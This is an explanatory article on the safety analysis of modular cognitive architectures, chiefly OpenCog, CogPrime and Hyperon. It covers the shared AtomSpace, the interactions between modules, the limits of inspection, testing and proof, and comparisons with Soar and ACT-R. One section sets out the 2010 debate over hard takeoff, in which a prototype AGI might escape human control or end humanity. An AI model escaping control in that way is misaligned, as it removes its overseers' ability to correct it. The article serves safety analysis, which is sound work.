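# Modular cognitive architectures (OpenCog, CogPrime) and how to analyse their safety

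## What a modular cognitive architecture is and what a safety analysis has to show

A cognitive architecture is a fixed arrangement of memories and processes meant to support intelligent behaviour across many tasks. A system built this way may learn new facts and skills every day, but it keeps the same types of memory and the same processes working on them. An architecture is modular when its designers divide it into modules, each with its own function and a stated way of exchanging information with the others. For example, one module might draw conclusions, another might learn procedures, and a third might handle goals.

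OpenCog is a software framework for building such systems. CogPrime is the fullest published design for a general intelligence on that framework, and Hyperon is the rewrite that replaced OpenCog. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel is the central figure in all three. He has aimed throughout to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle the range of problems people can, rather than a single task such as playing chess or sorting mail.

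In a safety analysis, an "interface" has to include everything through which one module can affect another, including memory that both can write to. Programmers usually use the word more narrowly, for the list of requests that one module may send to another.

CogPrime's modules all work on one shared store of knowledge, so they can affect each other through it even without a direct connection. The air in a house can link devices in the same way. Suppose a thermostat in the hall measures the air temperature and signals the boiler through a wire. The wiring diagram shows only that connection and leaves out the kitchen oven. If someone leaves the oven on with the door open during a cold snap, the hall warms up, the thermostat switches the boiler off, and the pipes in the attic freeze. Every device works as its manufacturer promised, but the oven affects the boiler through the air, which nobody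 thought to include in the diagram.

### What exists and what stayed on paper

Goertzel's first large-scale attempt was Webmind, a late-1990s project to run a large population of pattern-recognising programs across the internet, but the hardware of the time was inadequate. Its successor, the Novamente Cognition Engine, put all knowledge into a single network that its various cognitive processes acted on (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, *OpenCog Hyperon*, 2023). Novamente led to research papers and a few limited deployments, mostly in language processing and signal analysis. In 2008 its developers publicly released large parts of the code as OpenCog.

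The team's early showpiece was a virtual dog. In 2007 and 2008, its animated pets learned tricks in online worlds, and OpenCog still lists a virtual dog playing fetch among its "side quests", alongside work in robotics, finance and genomics. Unlike much of what follows, the dogs were working software. But a virtual dog playing fetch is very weak evidence about how a complete system would choose among goals or treat people.

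*CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) describes the complete system. Goertzel later expanded this long paper into the two volumes of *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), which run to over a thousand pages. He distinguishes the CogPrime design from the OpenCog software, since one could build other minds on OpenCog or build CogPrime on something else. He also warns that the code covers only part of the design, and refers readers to a separate guide for the maturity of each component. Nobody has finished the system, and much of the paper describes what he expects to emerge once it is finished and has had suitable experience and education.

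That matters for two of the fourteen key claims on which he bases the design. One is that an AGI with a commonsensically ethical goal system and rigorous reasoning under uncertainty should reliably behave more ethically than any human. The other is that a sufficiently advanced system of this type should be able to improve itself radically. Both are predictions about a machine that had been only partly built, so they are hypotheses rather than evidence of safety.

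OpenCog had problems with speed and ease of use. Two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to the neural-network library Torch and found the combination inefficient because OpenCog was much slower than the neural side. Around 2020, a group of developers began to consider rebuilding OpenCog almost from scratch. By May 2024, the OpenCog project listed the shared knowledge network and its supporting storage and networking as active, but the original modules for reasoning, program learning and attention as abandoned or obsolete in that codebase.

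Hyperon was still in progress when Goertzel and colleagues described it in 2023. Mitchell (2025) reports in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* that an alpha version came out in November 2025 and that Goertzel conceded work remained. According to an answer to Sandra (2025) on the project's forum, the alpha includes several versions of the knowledge store and several interpreters for MeTTa, Hyperon's own programming language. The developers of one interpreter call it production-ready in the notes to TrueAGI's *PeTTa v1.0* and claim that it runs code hundreds of times faster than Hyperon's experimental interpreter, but speed has no bearing on whether the programs are safe. The thinking modules are further behind. One port of the reasoner to Hyperon, *pln experimental*, has no published release, and its developers point anyone who wants something sturdier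 to a different repository.

So the releases up to spring 2026 give people a knowledge store, a language and ports of individual modules to experiment with, but none of them amounts to the integrated mind described in the 2012 paper. A safety analyst can check claims about the code by running it, but claims about CogPrime as a whole are about a design, so the analyst can only ask whether the mechanisms described would produce the promised results.

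### Inspecting, testing, verifying, and making a safety case

People say they have "checked" a system to mean any of four different activities, and a lot of bad safety reasoning comes from doing one of them and claiming the result of another.

Inspection means opening a part and reading what is in it. If an architecture stores its knowledge as explicit statements, an inspector can read them, which is a real advantage over a system that stores its knowledge in millions of unlabelled numbers. But inspection shows only what a part contains, not how the system will behave. Someone can see that a thermostat's dial is set to 18 degrees, but the boiler may still not come on at 17, because the dial may be loose.

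Testing means running the part and comparing what it does with what it ought to do. If a module fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So after three thousand clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. That is acceptable for a simple household appliance, but a module that acts a thousand times an hour could still fail about once an hour. The bound also applies only to situations like the ones the tester sampled, so three thousand trials of the oven in summer don't establish its failure rate in January.

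Verification means showing, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets a stated property. The thermostat has sixty possible temperature readings, forty dial settings and two switch positions, which makes 4,800 cases, and a computer can check them all in an instant. Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impossible as memory grows. A store of just 300 statements, each either present or absent, has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifying a system that large requires a proof about the system's rules that doesn't involve visiting each state. A successful proof covers every case, including those no tester would have thought of. But it covers only the property that someone wrote down, in the model of the world that someone assumed, so the thermostat in the house with the frozen pipes would have passed verification.

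A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated surroundings. Engineers in the nuclear and railway industries routinely write them. The claim for the house might be that the pipes will not freeze this winter. The evidence would include the proof about the thermostat and the boiler's test records. It would also have to cover how cold the winters get, what happens in a power cut, and whether anything besides the boiler, such as the oven, can warm the hall, because neither the proof nor the test records address these.

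A safety case can use all the other activities, but none of them can replace it. The usual mistake is to treat the result of one activity as if it established something stronger. For example, a developer reads the list of goals inside a system and predicts, from that inspection alone, that the system will pursue them. Goertzel's ethics claim is open to the same objection, because he infers how the whole machine will behave in the world from properties of two parts (good goals and sound inference). The claim may be true, but it needs an argument about everything else in the machine that can influence an action, and he himself describes the paper's overall argument as qualitative.

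### Proof before building, or building in order to learn

OpenCog was at the centre of an early and unusually direct dispute about how much safety analysis developers owe the rest of the world before they switch on something powerful. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had helped fund OpenCog's start in 2008 together with Goertzel's company Novamente, and Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the Institute. He and the Institute drifted apart after its leadership changed. By 2010, readers influenced by the Institute were telling him on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it would not kill everybody.

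He replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), which IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, republished. The "Scary Idea" is that progress toward advanced AGI, without a design for a provably non-dangerous one, will very probably end the human race. The wording is an opponent's. Goertzel says that he had found no clear argument for it in print, although he had at least skimmed everything that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known thinker, had written on the subject, and so he assembled one himself. Its premises run as follows:

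- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values may soon drift to something with no regard for them.
- Past a certain level of intelligence a machine is fairly likely to improve itself very fast (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff that does not begin from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

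The takeoff premise makes the case more than a list of gloomy guesses, because it limits learning by trial and error. Engineers can ordinarily learn from failed prototypes because they are still there to build the next one. If a prototype can escape human control in a short time, the first serious failure may also be the last. A good record up to that point would not help much, because the tests would have sampled a weaker machine in situations it could not escape, and the 3/*n* bound applies only to the conditions sampled. On this view, builders need proof because it is the only kind of evidence on the list that they could have beforehand and that would also cover untried cases. The probability of disaster does not have to be high for this argument to hold, because a disaster would kill everyone.

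Despite his title, Goertzel agrees that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he doubts that values are so fragile, and he thinks a hard takeoff is very unlikely before some system has plainly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human. He expected the field to approach that level gradually. He also points out that showing something frightening is possible doesn't show that it is likely.

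His better argument is that a theorem about safety needs a precise goal, and nobody knows how to reduce "safe" or "friendly" to one, because people grasp their own values mostly through practice and empathy and hardly at all through definitions. He adds that a proof applies to a mathematical computer rather than the physical machine, and that any general intelligence running on affordable hardware will probably be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but he thought it needed far too much computing power to build. If he is right, requiring a proof first would in practice mean never building an AGI, while people go on dying of diseases it might cure and less careful groups continue their own work. He proposes instead to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and game characters, study their ethics as well as their cognition, develop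 a theory from the results, and only then decide collectively what to do next. Pausing is one of the options he lists for that stage.

His argument about specification is very strong, because it addresses the weakest part of verification. His argument about physics is much weaker, since every bridge also rests on calculations that a revision of physics could in principle upset. His argument from unpredictability proves less than he needs. Nobody can predict the moves of a strong chess program, yet a programmer can prove that it will never make an illegal one. He also suggests a milder reading of "provably" safe, which requires mathematical arguments plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. This is close to a safety case, and the two camps would have disagreed much less if both had accepted it.

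The remaining question is whether evidence from weak systems carries over to strong ones. Goertzel's programme depends on this, and his own later forecasts make it harder. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a debate with Shapira that was online by June 2026, he says he expects human-level AGI around 2029 and a massive increase in capability six to twelve months later. Researchers would then have less than a year to study a human-level system before something well beyond it arrived, so nearly all of the theory would have to come from machines less capable than people. Goertzel told Shapira that he would still speed research up if he could. The Institute's position has a comparable gap, because waiting for a proof makes sense only if there is a specified property to prove. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) takes a position between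 the two, arguing that guarantees are unlikely but that there are options besides throttling AGI development and plunging ahead recklessly.

Anyone in that middle ground needs to know how much a partial check is worth. An analyst can inspect and test explicit modules separately, and perhaps prove something about the smaller ones. But Goertzel expects intelligence to come from the modules working together. His central hypothesis is cognitive synergy, the principle that modules should help one another past obstacles while they are working, and he expects the important structures to emerge across the whole knowledge base. If he is right, the behaviour that matters most for safety arises from interactions between modules, so it is unclear whether dividing a mind into explicit modules makes its safety easier or harder to establish.

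## Listing the modules and what each can change

Analysing a system part by part requires a list of the parts and what each can read and change. For CogPrime, most of the work is in establishing what each part can change, because the architecture diagrams show each process's main job, but most processes also do things well outside it. The same list is a sensible starting point for Hyperon, since Goertzel and colleagues describe CogPrime as Hyperon's "historical default cognitive model".

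### Atoms and the AtomSpace

CogPrime keeps most of its knowledge in the AtomSpace, one shared network of nodes and links, which are both called Atoms. A node can represent an object, a word, a number, a procedure or a fragment of a concept. A link represents a relation between nodes or between other links.

Goertzel illustrates this with three of his belongings. One node stands for a group, three nodes stand for the objects in it, and three more hold the phrases "Ben's watch", "Ben's passport" and "Ben's necklace". Each object has two links, one to the group and one to its phrase, which brings the total to thirteen Atoms. None of them records that Ben owns anything, because the word "Ben's" is only part of each phrase's unanalysed text.

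"Cats eat mice" needs only five Atoms:

```
EvaluationLink
    PredicateNode eat
    ListLink
        ConceptNode cat
        ConceptNode mouse
```

The ListLink keeps its contents in order, so swapping the last two lines would produce mice that eat cats.

Each Atom also has two pairs of numbers. Its truth value is a strength (how probable the statement is) and a confidence (how much evidence supports it). Its attention value is a short-term importance, which helps decide how much processing the Atom gets now, and a long-term importance, which helps decide whether it stays in memory. A process can change the AtomSpace by creating an Atom, deleting one, or adjusting either pair of numbers. Changes to attention are the easiest to overlook, because the statement stays in place with the same truth value but other processes may stop using it.

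Deletion isn't necessarily permanent. The design stores a concept such as "tower" both as a small core of explicit links and as a much larger pattern of weak associations spread over many Atoms. If the core disappears, Goertzel expects the system to be able to rebuild it from the associations after some effort. So an analyst who sees that a process has removed an unwanted Atom still has to check which other processes could restore it.

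### Six kinds of memory and seven processes

Goertzel divides memory into six kinds, most of which have a process of their own:

- Declarative memory holds facts, in the form of logical links with truth values. The reasoner, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), draws uncertain conclusions from them.
- Procedural memory holds know-how, in the form of small programs. MOSES learns new programs by evolutionary search, which means that it varies a population of candidate programs and keeps the ones that score best. A simpler search handles the easy cases.
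- Sensory memory holds what the system sees, hears and feels. A layered neural network processes the raw signals, and Goertzel's example of a suitable one is a deep-learning system called DeSTIN.
- Episodic memory holds events, remembered or imagined. An internal simulator replays them in a virtual world with roughly realistic physics.
- Attentional memory records what is worth thinking about. ECAN distributes importance among Atoms as if it were money.
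- Intentional memory holds goals. The designers put in the top-level goals, or ubergoals, and PLN derives subgoals from them.

Goertzel deliberately made goals ordinary Atoms rather than giving them their own subsystem. PLN reasons about them, and ECAN allocates currency to them. The "goal system" consists of this arrangement and two other mechanisms: goals pass currency to their subgoals, and action selection picks procedures that seem likely to achieve goals that have plenty of currency.

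A seventh process, concept creation, is not tied to any single kind of memory. It blends existing concepts into new ones, searches the network for recurring patterns, and stores those patterns as new Atoms. Goertzel describes several separate programs for concept creation, so there are more than seven processes in total.

Goertzel gave CogPrime several processes for efficiency. He thinks one memory and one method could in principle handle every kind of pattern, but would be too slow on existing computers. The processes are therefore divided by speciality, and an analyst shouldn't assume that the divisions work as barriers, since nobody designed them to.

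More than one module can change the rules that guide action. These rules, called cognitive schematics, are stored in the form "in context C, procedure P leads to goal G", with a truth value attached. Different processes can fill in different parts. In Goertzel's virtual dog examples, MOSES can find a procedure that pleases the owner when there is a ball nearby and the owner says "fetch". PLN can look for a context in which begging will produce food, which will probably involve a friendly person. PLN can also supply a new goal. For example, a hungry dog notices that other dogs are often on their way to food, so it acquires the subgoal of following them.

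### The block-building example

Goertzel uses a thought experiment to show all of this working together. A teacher tells a robot or game character, "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before." After a few false starts, the agent builds an object with four wheels and a chassis, but also a torso, arms and a head, and calls it a "car man". Nobody has run this on a complete CogPrime, and Goertzel warns that the events would overlap rather than follow one another neatly. Roughly, though, they go like this:

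1. Language processing turns the request into Atoms, and the agent retrieves memories of building things that people liked.
2. The goal system puts a lot of currency behind the ubergoal of pleasing the teacher, because there are clear ways to achieve it. The ubergoal of gaining knowledge gets less.
3. PLN has derived links between possible activities and the favoured goal, so action selection starts some experimental building. Records of past activity suggest trying ideas out internally first, so some currency goes to the simulator.
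4. The same records suggest that new concepts often surprise people. Concept creation therefore gets more currency, and it comes up with "car-man" along with plenty of ideas that the agent doesn't use.
5. ECAN raises the importance of Atoms related to the chosen idea, which brings specific plans for building it to the fore.
6. MOSES learns a procedure for making an arm, and PLN or the simulator estimates how well the procedure would work. PLN also predicts that something tall and thin may fall over, and guesses how the structure will look to the teacher.
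7. Perception supplies a record of each structure as it goes up. When an attempt fails, its Atoms lose most of their short-term importance but may keep enough long-term importance for the agent to recall them later.
8. The teacher calls the result beautiful. ECAN passes importance back to the Atoms and processes that contributed, and some of them may gain links to the goal Atom that represents "good" in this context.

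The reason the agent built a car man and not, say, a bridge lies in steps 3 to 5, which already involve PLN, the goal system, the simulator, concept creation and ECAN. Step 8 makes the agent's later choices harder to explain, because one sentence of praise changes numbers and links that several processes will use the next time it builds something.

Goertzel thinks the design is hard to test meaningfully until someone has built nearly all of it, because even this childish task involves nearly all of the processes.

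### What each process can read and write

His descriptions give a minimum list of what each process can read and write. Writing includes changing the numbers attached to an Atom.

| Kind of Atom | Read by | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and logical links, with their truth values | PLN, MOSES, simulator, concept creation, goal system | PLN, MOSES, simulator, concept creation |
| Procedures | PLN, MOSES, simulator, goal system | MOSES, concept creation |
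| Attention values, and the association links that importance spreads along | All seven | ECAN, PLN, goal system |
| Goals | PLN, MOSES, ECAN, simulator, goal system | PLN, concept creation (designers supply the ubergoals) |
| Percepts and remembered episodes | PLN, MOSES, simulator, concept creation | Perception network, simulator |

Some of these entries describe indirect effects. For example, MOSES writes programs, which the system can convert into logical links for PLN to use. The simulator affects a truth value when the system runs an imagined situation several times and counts the results. A few entries are based on a single sentence by Goertzel, so the code of a finished system might differ.

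At least two processes write each kind of Atom, so an analyst can't tell which process wrote a bad Atom from its kind alone. The number of possible interactions is a bigger problem. Seven processes form 21 pairs and 35 triples, and two processes can interact if one writes something the other reads. ECAN, PLN and the goal system all write attention values, which every process reads, so the fifteen pairs that include at least one of these three can interact. The other six pairs can interact through logical links and percepts. The analyst therefore can't rule out any pair or triple. An eighth process would raise the totals to 28 pairs and 56 triples.

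In a more conventional design, an analyst could rule out many of these combinations at the start, because most modules couldn't access each other's data. Goertzel describes no such restrictions for the AtomSpace. An engineer could add some, for instance by letting only PLN change truth values. But then MOSES and the simulator could no longer contribute what they had learned without going through PLN, and the designers want those contributions.

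### Coupling as a design principle

The designers want cognitive synergy between the modules, which *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011) describes as processes that serve different types of memory helping one another.

Synergy is meant to deal with combinatorial explosion. If a reasoner has ten possible moves at every step, there are 100 million possible chains of eight steps. If hints from elsewhere cut the choice to three moves, there are only 6,561. PLN can get such hints from ECAN's importance values, from patterns in earlier chains of reasoning, or from MOSES. The same problem arises in MOSES because the number of possible programs grows very rapidly with their length. PLN can help by working out which earlier solutions are relevant to a new problem.

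One of Goertzel's examples shows how PLN could hand a problem off to MOSES. A robot in a preschool has to predict whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN tries the promising lines of reasoning but reaches no confident conclusion. The system then gives MOSES lists of people who did and didn't become regulars, and MOSES finds that older men in ties tend not to come back. If Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, PLN can infer that a tuxedo is a similar kind of fancy dress and extend the rule to him. The conclusion would combine MOSES's pattern with PLN's inference about tuxedos, so an inspector would need the records of both to explain it.

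Goertzel says that the design depends on this. He writes that the logic-based and network-like sides of the system's knowledge function "not in the manner of a multimodular system", because truth values and attention values are weights on the same nodes and links. He contrasts this with CLARION, an architecture that keeps explicit rules and implicit knowledge in separate stores. In his account, even the meaning of a cognitive schematic lies largely in the activity that ECAN sets off around it. He also says that the essence of CogPrime is that its structures and processes work in a "closely coupled way", and that the same components in separate "black boxes" would achieve less. He expects the individual processes to succumb to combinatorial explosion without synergy.

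Goertzel makes this strong claim on little evidence. He reports that the team had proved no theorems about these synergies and had seen them in practice only in simple cases. If he is right, separating the modules would make the system safer to analyse mainly by making it less intelligent. Otherwise, someone could separate them without losing much.

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) puts the idea into mathematics, using CogPrime's later name, PrimeAGI. The model represents each process by the changes it makes to the state of the memory. It defines a notion of "stuckness", and two processes have synergy if they can help each other when they get stuck. The full version compares the costs of different routes through diagrams from category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them. In simplified form, suppose PLN has a problem that it could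 solve alone at cost *c*(PLN). It could also take a detour: translate the problem for MOSES, let MOSES solve it, and translate the answer back. The detour is worthwhile when

*c*(translate) + *c*(MOSES) + *c*(translate back) < *c*(PLN).

So anything that makes translation cheaper makes synergy more common, and it also gives each process more influence over the others.

The general model allows even more interaction than the table shows. When an item in memory becomes active, it acts in principle on every other item there, though often with no effect. It may delete the other item, create a new one, or trigger an action in the outside world. The paper also conjectures that most operations involved in human-like thought either merge two nodes or split one, and a merged node inherits the links of both parents. In the block-building story, "car-man" could therefore start with links that PLN had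 written about cars and others it had written about people, although PLN had never evaluated whether they hold for a mixture of the two.

### Soar and ACT-R

Two older architectures, Soar and ACT-R, put much tighter limits on how modules can affect each other. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), learning in both systems cannot change the set of modules or the connections between them. Apart from one direct connection between perception and movement, the modules exchange data only through working memory, which holds whatever matters to the current situation. Laird has long led the work on Soar, so he is well informed about it but not neutral.

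ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of small buffers, each of which holds one bundle of labelled values at a time. When a rule requests a fact from long-term memory, the fact overwrites the request in the same buffer, and the memory handles only one request at a time. The system also selects one rule at a time. Researchers who model people assume that each selection takes about 50 milliseconds, so a simulated hour contains at most 72,000 selections. A full log of them would be tedious for a person to read, but a computer can store and search it.

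Soar has a single working memory with no size limit, made up of three-part statements. *CogRec* (2025), a paper about a recommendation system built on Soar, gives the example of a statement that a user likes the science-fiction genre. Soar runs a fixed cycle of five phases: input, propose, select, apply and output. Many rules can fire at once to propose operators, Soar's units of deliberate action, but the system selects only one operator per cycle. *Score* explains that rules can add information to working memory, but only operators can modify what is already there. If Soar can't choose an operator, it opens a substate. As *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes, it then runs the same decision cycle to resolve the impasse, whereas CogPrime would call in a different process.

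ACT-R and Soar also track how recently and how often the system has used a piece of knowledge, and they use this to choose what to retrieve. Laird describes a "wall" that prevents rules from reading these figures or changing them directly. The separation is incomplete, because an agent can rehearse a fact to make it easier to retrieve and can notice that a retrieval was slow. CogPrime stores the corresponding figures on the same Atoms that all its processes work on, and its goals use them as a currency.

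Soar's operators can modify anything in its shared working memory except the status reports that modules post there, so a bad operator can do damage anywhere else in it. But deliberate changes pass through one selection step in a known order, so an analyst can watch them in one place even though the memory is shared. Soar's behaviour can also change while its wiring stays fixed. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) points out that Soar can write new rules into its own long-term memory, and compares this to a program updating its source code.

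Narrow interfaces also have a drawback. Laird notes that ACT-R's limits lead developers of real-world applications to add buffers for particular tasks. Each of these buffers is another interface to check. Goertzel would see this as support for his approach, since he thinks both architectures have significant shortcomings as routes to general intelligence.

### Simon's test for real modules

A system can have named modules and still behave as a single unit. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, gave a way to judge how separate a system's parts are. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible, and the connections inside each subsystem are generally stronger.

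Herbert Simon's example, which Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises, is heat flowing through an insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles. If a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every five minutes, and a difference between two rooms halves every five hours, then after an hour the first has shrunk to 1/4,096 of its original size and the second to only 87%. Someone studying one room for an hour can therefore ignore the rest of the building, but over a week they would also need the average temperature of each room.

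Simon also described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who gets no feedback faces 100^10 combinations and needs about 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at the right setting, he needs about 500 attempts on average. For a safety analyst, the click corresponds to a check on one module that stays valid whatever the other modules do. With such checks, the total work is the sum of the work for each module rather than the product.

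The speed of interactions matters as well as their strength. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later commentary in which Mie Augier and Simon describe interaction within components as both denser and more rapid than interaction between them. CogPrime deliberately departs from this pattern in both respects. One of Goertzel's key claims is that each process should be sensitive to the details of the others' internal representations, which makes the connections dense, and that help from other processes shouldn't cause unreasonable delays, which makes them fast. According to the introduction to a journal reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, Simon hoped that the interactions which don't fit a system's hierarchy would be the less important ones, whereas Goertzel is betting that they will matter more.

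The design doesn't settle how strong each connection would be in practice. Hand-offs from PLN to MOSES might be fairly rare, because PLN uses MOSES only when it is stuck and converting knowledge from one form to another can take a lot of computation. ECAN's influence would be much more constant, since importance values help PLN choose which steps to explore. An analyst could measure the difference on a running system, but nobody has finished a CogPrime that could produce the full log. In the 2017 model, if two processes are independent, the probability of a combined change is the product of the separate probabilities. Suppose PLN revises statements about a certain topic in 10% of logged intervals and ECAN promotes that topic in 20%. If they are independent, both should happen in 2% of intervals. If the log shows 12%, either one process is driving the other or something else is driving both,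 such as a teacher who talks about the topic often.

Until someone does, the analyst has to draw boundaries from the design and from how people have used the parts. MOSES can reasonably be treated as a real module, because people have run it for biological data analysis without the rest of the system. So can the simulator, since CogPrime can work with many different simulation engines. Perception is less clear. Goertzel suspects that a robot could perform reasonably well with its perception network as a black box, but that robust intelligence would need direct links between that network's nodes and CogPrime's own.

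PLN, ECAN, the goal system and concept creation are much harder to separate. Goals are Atoms that PLN links and ECAN allocates attention to, and concept creation adds to the material they all work on. It makes sense to treat these four as one unit, and to keep perception separate only if its developers build it as a black box. That leaves four units, with six pairs and four triples to examine instead of 21 and 35. This saves less work than it appears to, because the largest unit contains the reasoning, attention and goals, and the analyst has to check it as a whole.

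## Reading what the system knows

PLN, ECAN, the goal system and concept creation may be too closely connected to check separately, but they all store their results in the AtomSpace, which an inspector can read. This access is the main safety advantage of explicit storage. The inspector can look up a statement, see the strength and confidence the system assigns it, and in principle trace it to its sources.

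Goertzel's position implies that an inspector should expect to understand part of what is in the store. He rejects both the view that a mind's contents are best understood purely as logical propositions and the view that such systems are too complex for anyone to hope to work out how they represent any particular thing.

### Querying the AtomSpace

A component called the pattern matcher searches the AtomSpace. The AGI Manual's *The Pattern Matcher*, an unofficial guide to Hyperon, describes a query as a partly completed graph. The inspector leaves a blank, and the matcher finds every way to fill it with Atoms from the store. Suppose the store holds the five Atoms for "cats eat mice" and the inspector wants to know what cats eat. In simplified notation, the query is:

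```
EvaluationLink
    PredicateNode eat
    ListLink
        ConceptNode cat
        VariableNode $food
```

The answer is:

```
$food = ConceptNode mouse
```

If the store also had a link for cats eating fish, the matcher would return both.

The inspector learns much less from an empty answer, which means only that no stored link fits the pattern. The store might contain "cats are predators" and "predators eat mice", and PLN could infer "cats eat mice" from them a second later. The fact might also be stored in another form. Goertzel gives two equivalent ways to record that someone eats something, as a relation called "eat" or as membership in a set called "EatingEvents", and a query written for one can miss the other.

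The meaning of a link's strength also depends on the kind of link. One of Goertzel's examples links jumping off a cliff to being dead within five seconds. A PredictiveImplicationLink between the two gives the probability of death given the jump, while a SequentialANDLink gives the probability that both happen in that order. If one person in a million jumps and nine in ten of those die, the first link has a strength of 0.9 and the second 0.0000009. On some other links, including the one for "eat", the strength is a degree, such as how fully something belongs to a set, rather than a probability.

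Context can also get lost. Goertzel's example of a contextual statement is that he is incompetent at golf. The design stores this as a link inside another link. The inner link records that he is incompetent, and the outer link restricts that to golf. A carelessly written query for incompetent people could return only the inner link.

The inspector also needs the link definitions for the version that is running. OpenCog's *Atom types* warns that the project's books mention some types that developers never implemented or implemented differently.

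Querying an OpenCog store can change its contents. Queries are themselves graphs, as *Pattern Matcher Examples* points out, so entering one can add to the store. In *chainer and cog-execute ignore grounded atoms and assume erroneous (default) truth values*, Linas explains a case where a user's query had two conditions, that someone was hungry and that Alice was thirsty. The user had written both with StateLinks, which allow only one current state for each thing, so entering the query recorded Alice as thirsty. The matcher then ignored that condition because it contained no blank and was trivially present in the store. Inspectors should therefore work on a copy of the store.

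### Tracing a statement to its sources

A truth value doesn't show where the evidence came from. Two statements can have the same strength and confidence even though one rests on a robot's own observations and the other on what a single teacher repeatedly told it. To tell them apart, the inspector needs a record of which process wrote each link, when, and from which premises.

CogPrime has link types suited to this kind of record. An ExecutionLink can record that the system ran a procedure with a certain input, and an AtTimeLink can attach a time to an event. A developer could require every process to leave such a record whenever it creates or changes an Atom.

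People would struggle to read the full history of even one conclusion. If every conclusion rests on two premises, tracing one back ten steps can lead to 1,024 starting statements. But a computer can also search the records forward, from a premise to the conclusions that depend on it. If an engineer discovers that a camera was faulty last Tuesday, this search would find every conclusion that relied on its reports from that day. Without the records, the engineer could delete those reports but leave in place everything PLN had inferred from them.

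Even a perfect record of premises shows only which statements PLN used, not which relevant statements it left out because ECAN had given them little importance. The conclusion can therefore be one-sided even if each step in the derivation is sound.

### Labels that don't show what an Atom means

Most Atoms have no English label. Goertzel says that most ConceptNodes will look to a human like groupings of links to other groupings of links. Even "ConceptNode cat" is shorthand for an anonymous node with a link to the word "cat". That link is itself an uncertain statement in the store, with a strength below 1 because the word has several senses.

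The system also forms concepts that nobody taught it. Goertzel imagines a virtual dog that has trouble predicting which other dogs will be mean to it, notices what the mean ones have in common, and forms the concept "pit bull". The inspector would find an unlabelled node connected to several dogs and some of their features. "Pit bull" and "mean dog" would both be reasonable names for it, but they lead to different predictions about how the virtual dog will react to a gentle pit bull, so the inspector should introduce one and see what the virtual dog does.

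Labels supplied by programmers can mislead people even more, because they look authoritative. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised AI researchers for giving programs and data structures names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". As quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he suggested that a researcher who has called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034", then see whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* extends the test to replacing all the suggestive names at once. That turns "cats eat mice" into:

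```
EvaluationLink
    PredicateNode G1
    ListLink
        ConceptNode G2
        ConceptNode G3
```

PLN would draw the same conclusions from this as before, because it works with the links and their numbers, not the English words, which were there for the reader. On their own, the five Atoms show only that some relation holds between two things in a certain order, which is far less than a concept of a cat.

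Goertzel has a partial answer, since he agrees that a node's meaning comes from its links to other Atoms. If G2 has thousands of links to things a robot has seen and done, and becomes active when a cat walks in, there is good reason to label it "cat". An analyst can test this by removing the names and asking a colleague to identify the cat node from its connections and activity. The same doubt applies to nodes labelled as goals, where a mistake would matter more.

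McDermott was especially critical of the misuse of "is a", spending three pages on it according to Dr. Dobb's. CogPrime avoids some of the ambiguity by splitting the relation into several types. In Goertzel's examples, a SubsetLink connects salmon to fish because salmon are a kind of fish, while an IntensionalInheritanceLink connects whales to fish because whales share many of the properties of fish. An inspector who reads both links as "is a" will wrongly conclude that the system classifies whales as a kind of fish.

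### Reading the programs that MOSES writes

MOSES's programs should be among the easier parts of the system to read. MOSES normalizes the programs it searches over, putting them into a standard form, which can remove a lot of clutter. For example, "older, and either wears a tie or is a man who wears a tie" reduces to "older and wears a tie". Goertzel also wants all the learning processes to favour simple solutions.

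The rule from the preschool example, that older men in ties tend not to become regular visitors, fits on one line. A reader can see exactly which people it covers but not why it works. Perhaps the men in ties were school inspectors. If so, the rule will fail when the school hires a music teacher who dresses formally, and the reader could not tell this from the program.

A short program can also be obscure, for instance if it compares two raw sensor readings with an unexplained threshold. Some procedure nodes only point to a C++ function, so the graph contains little more than a name, and the inspector has to read the source code as well.

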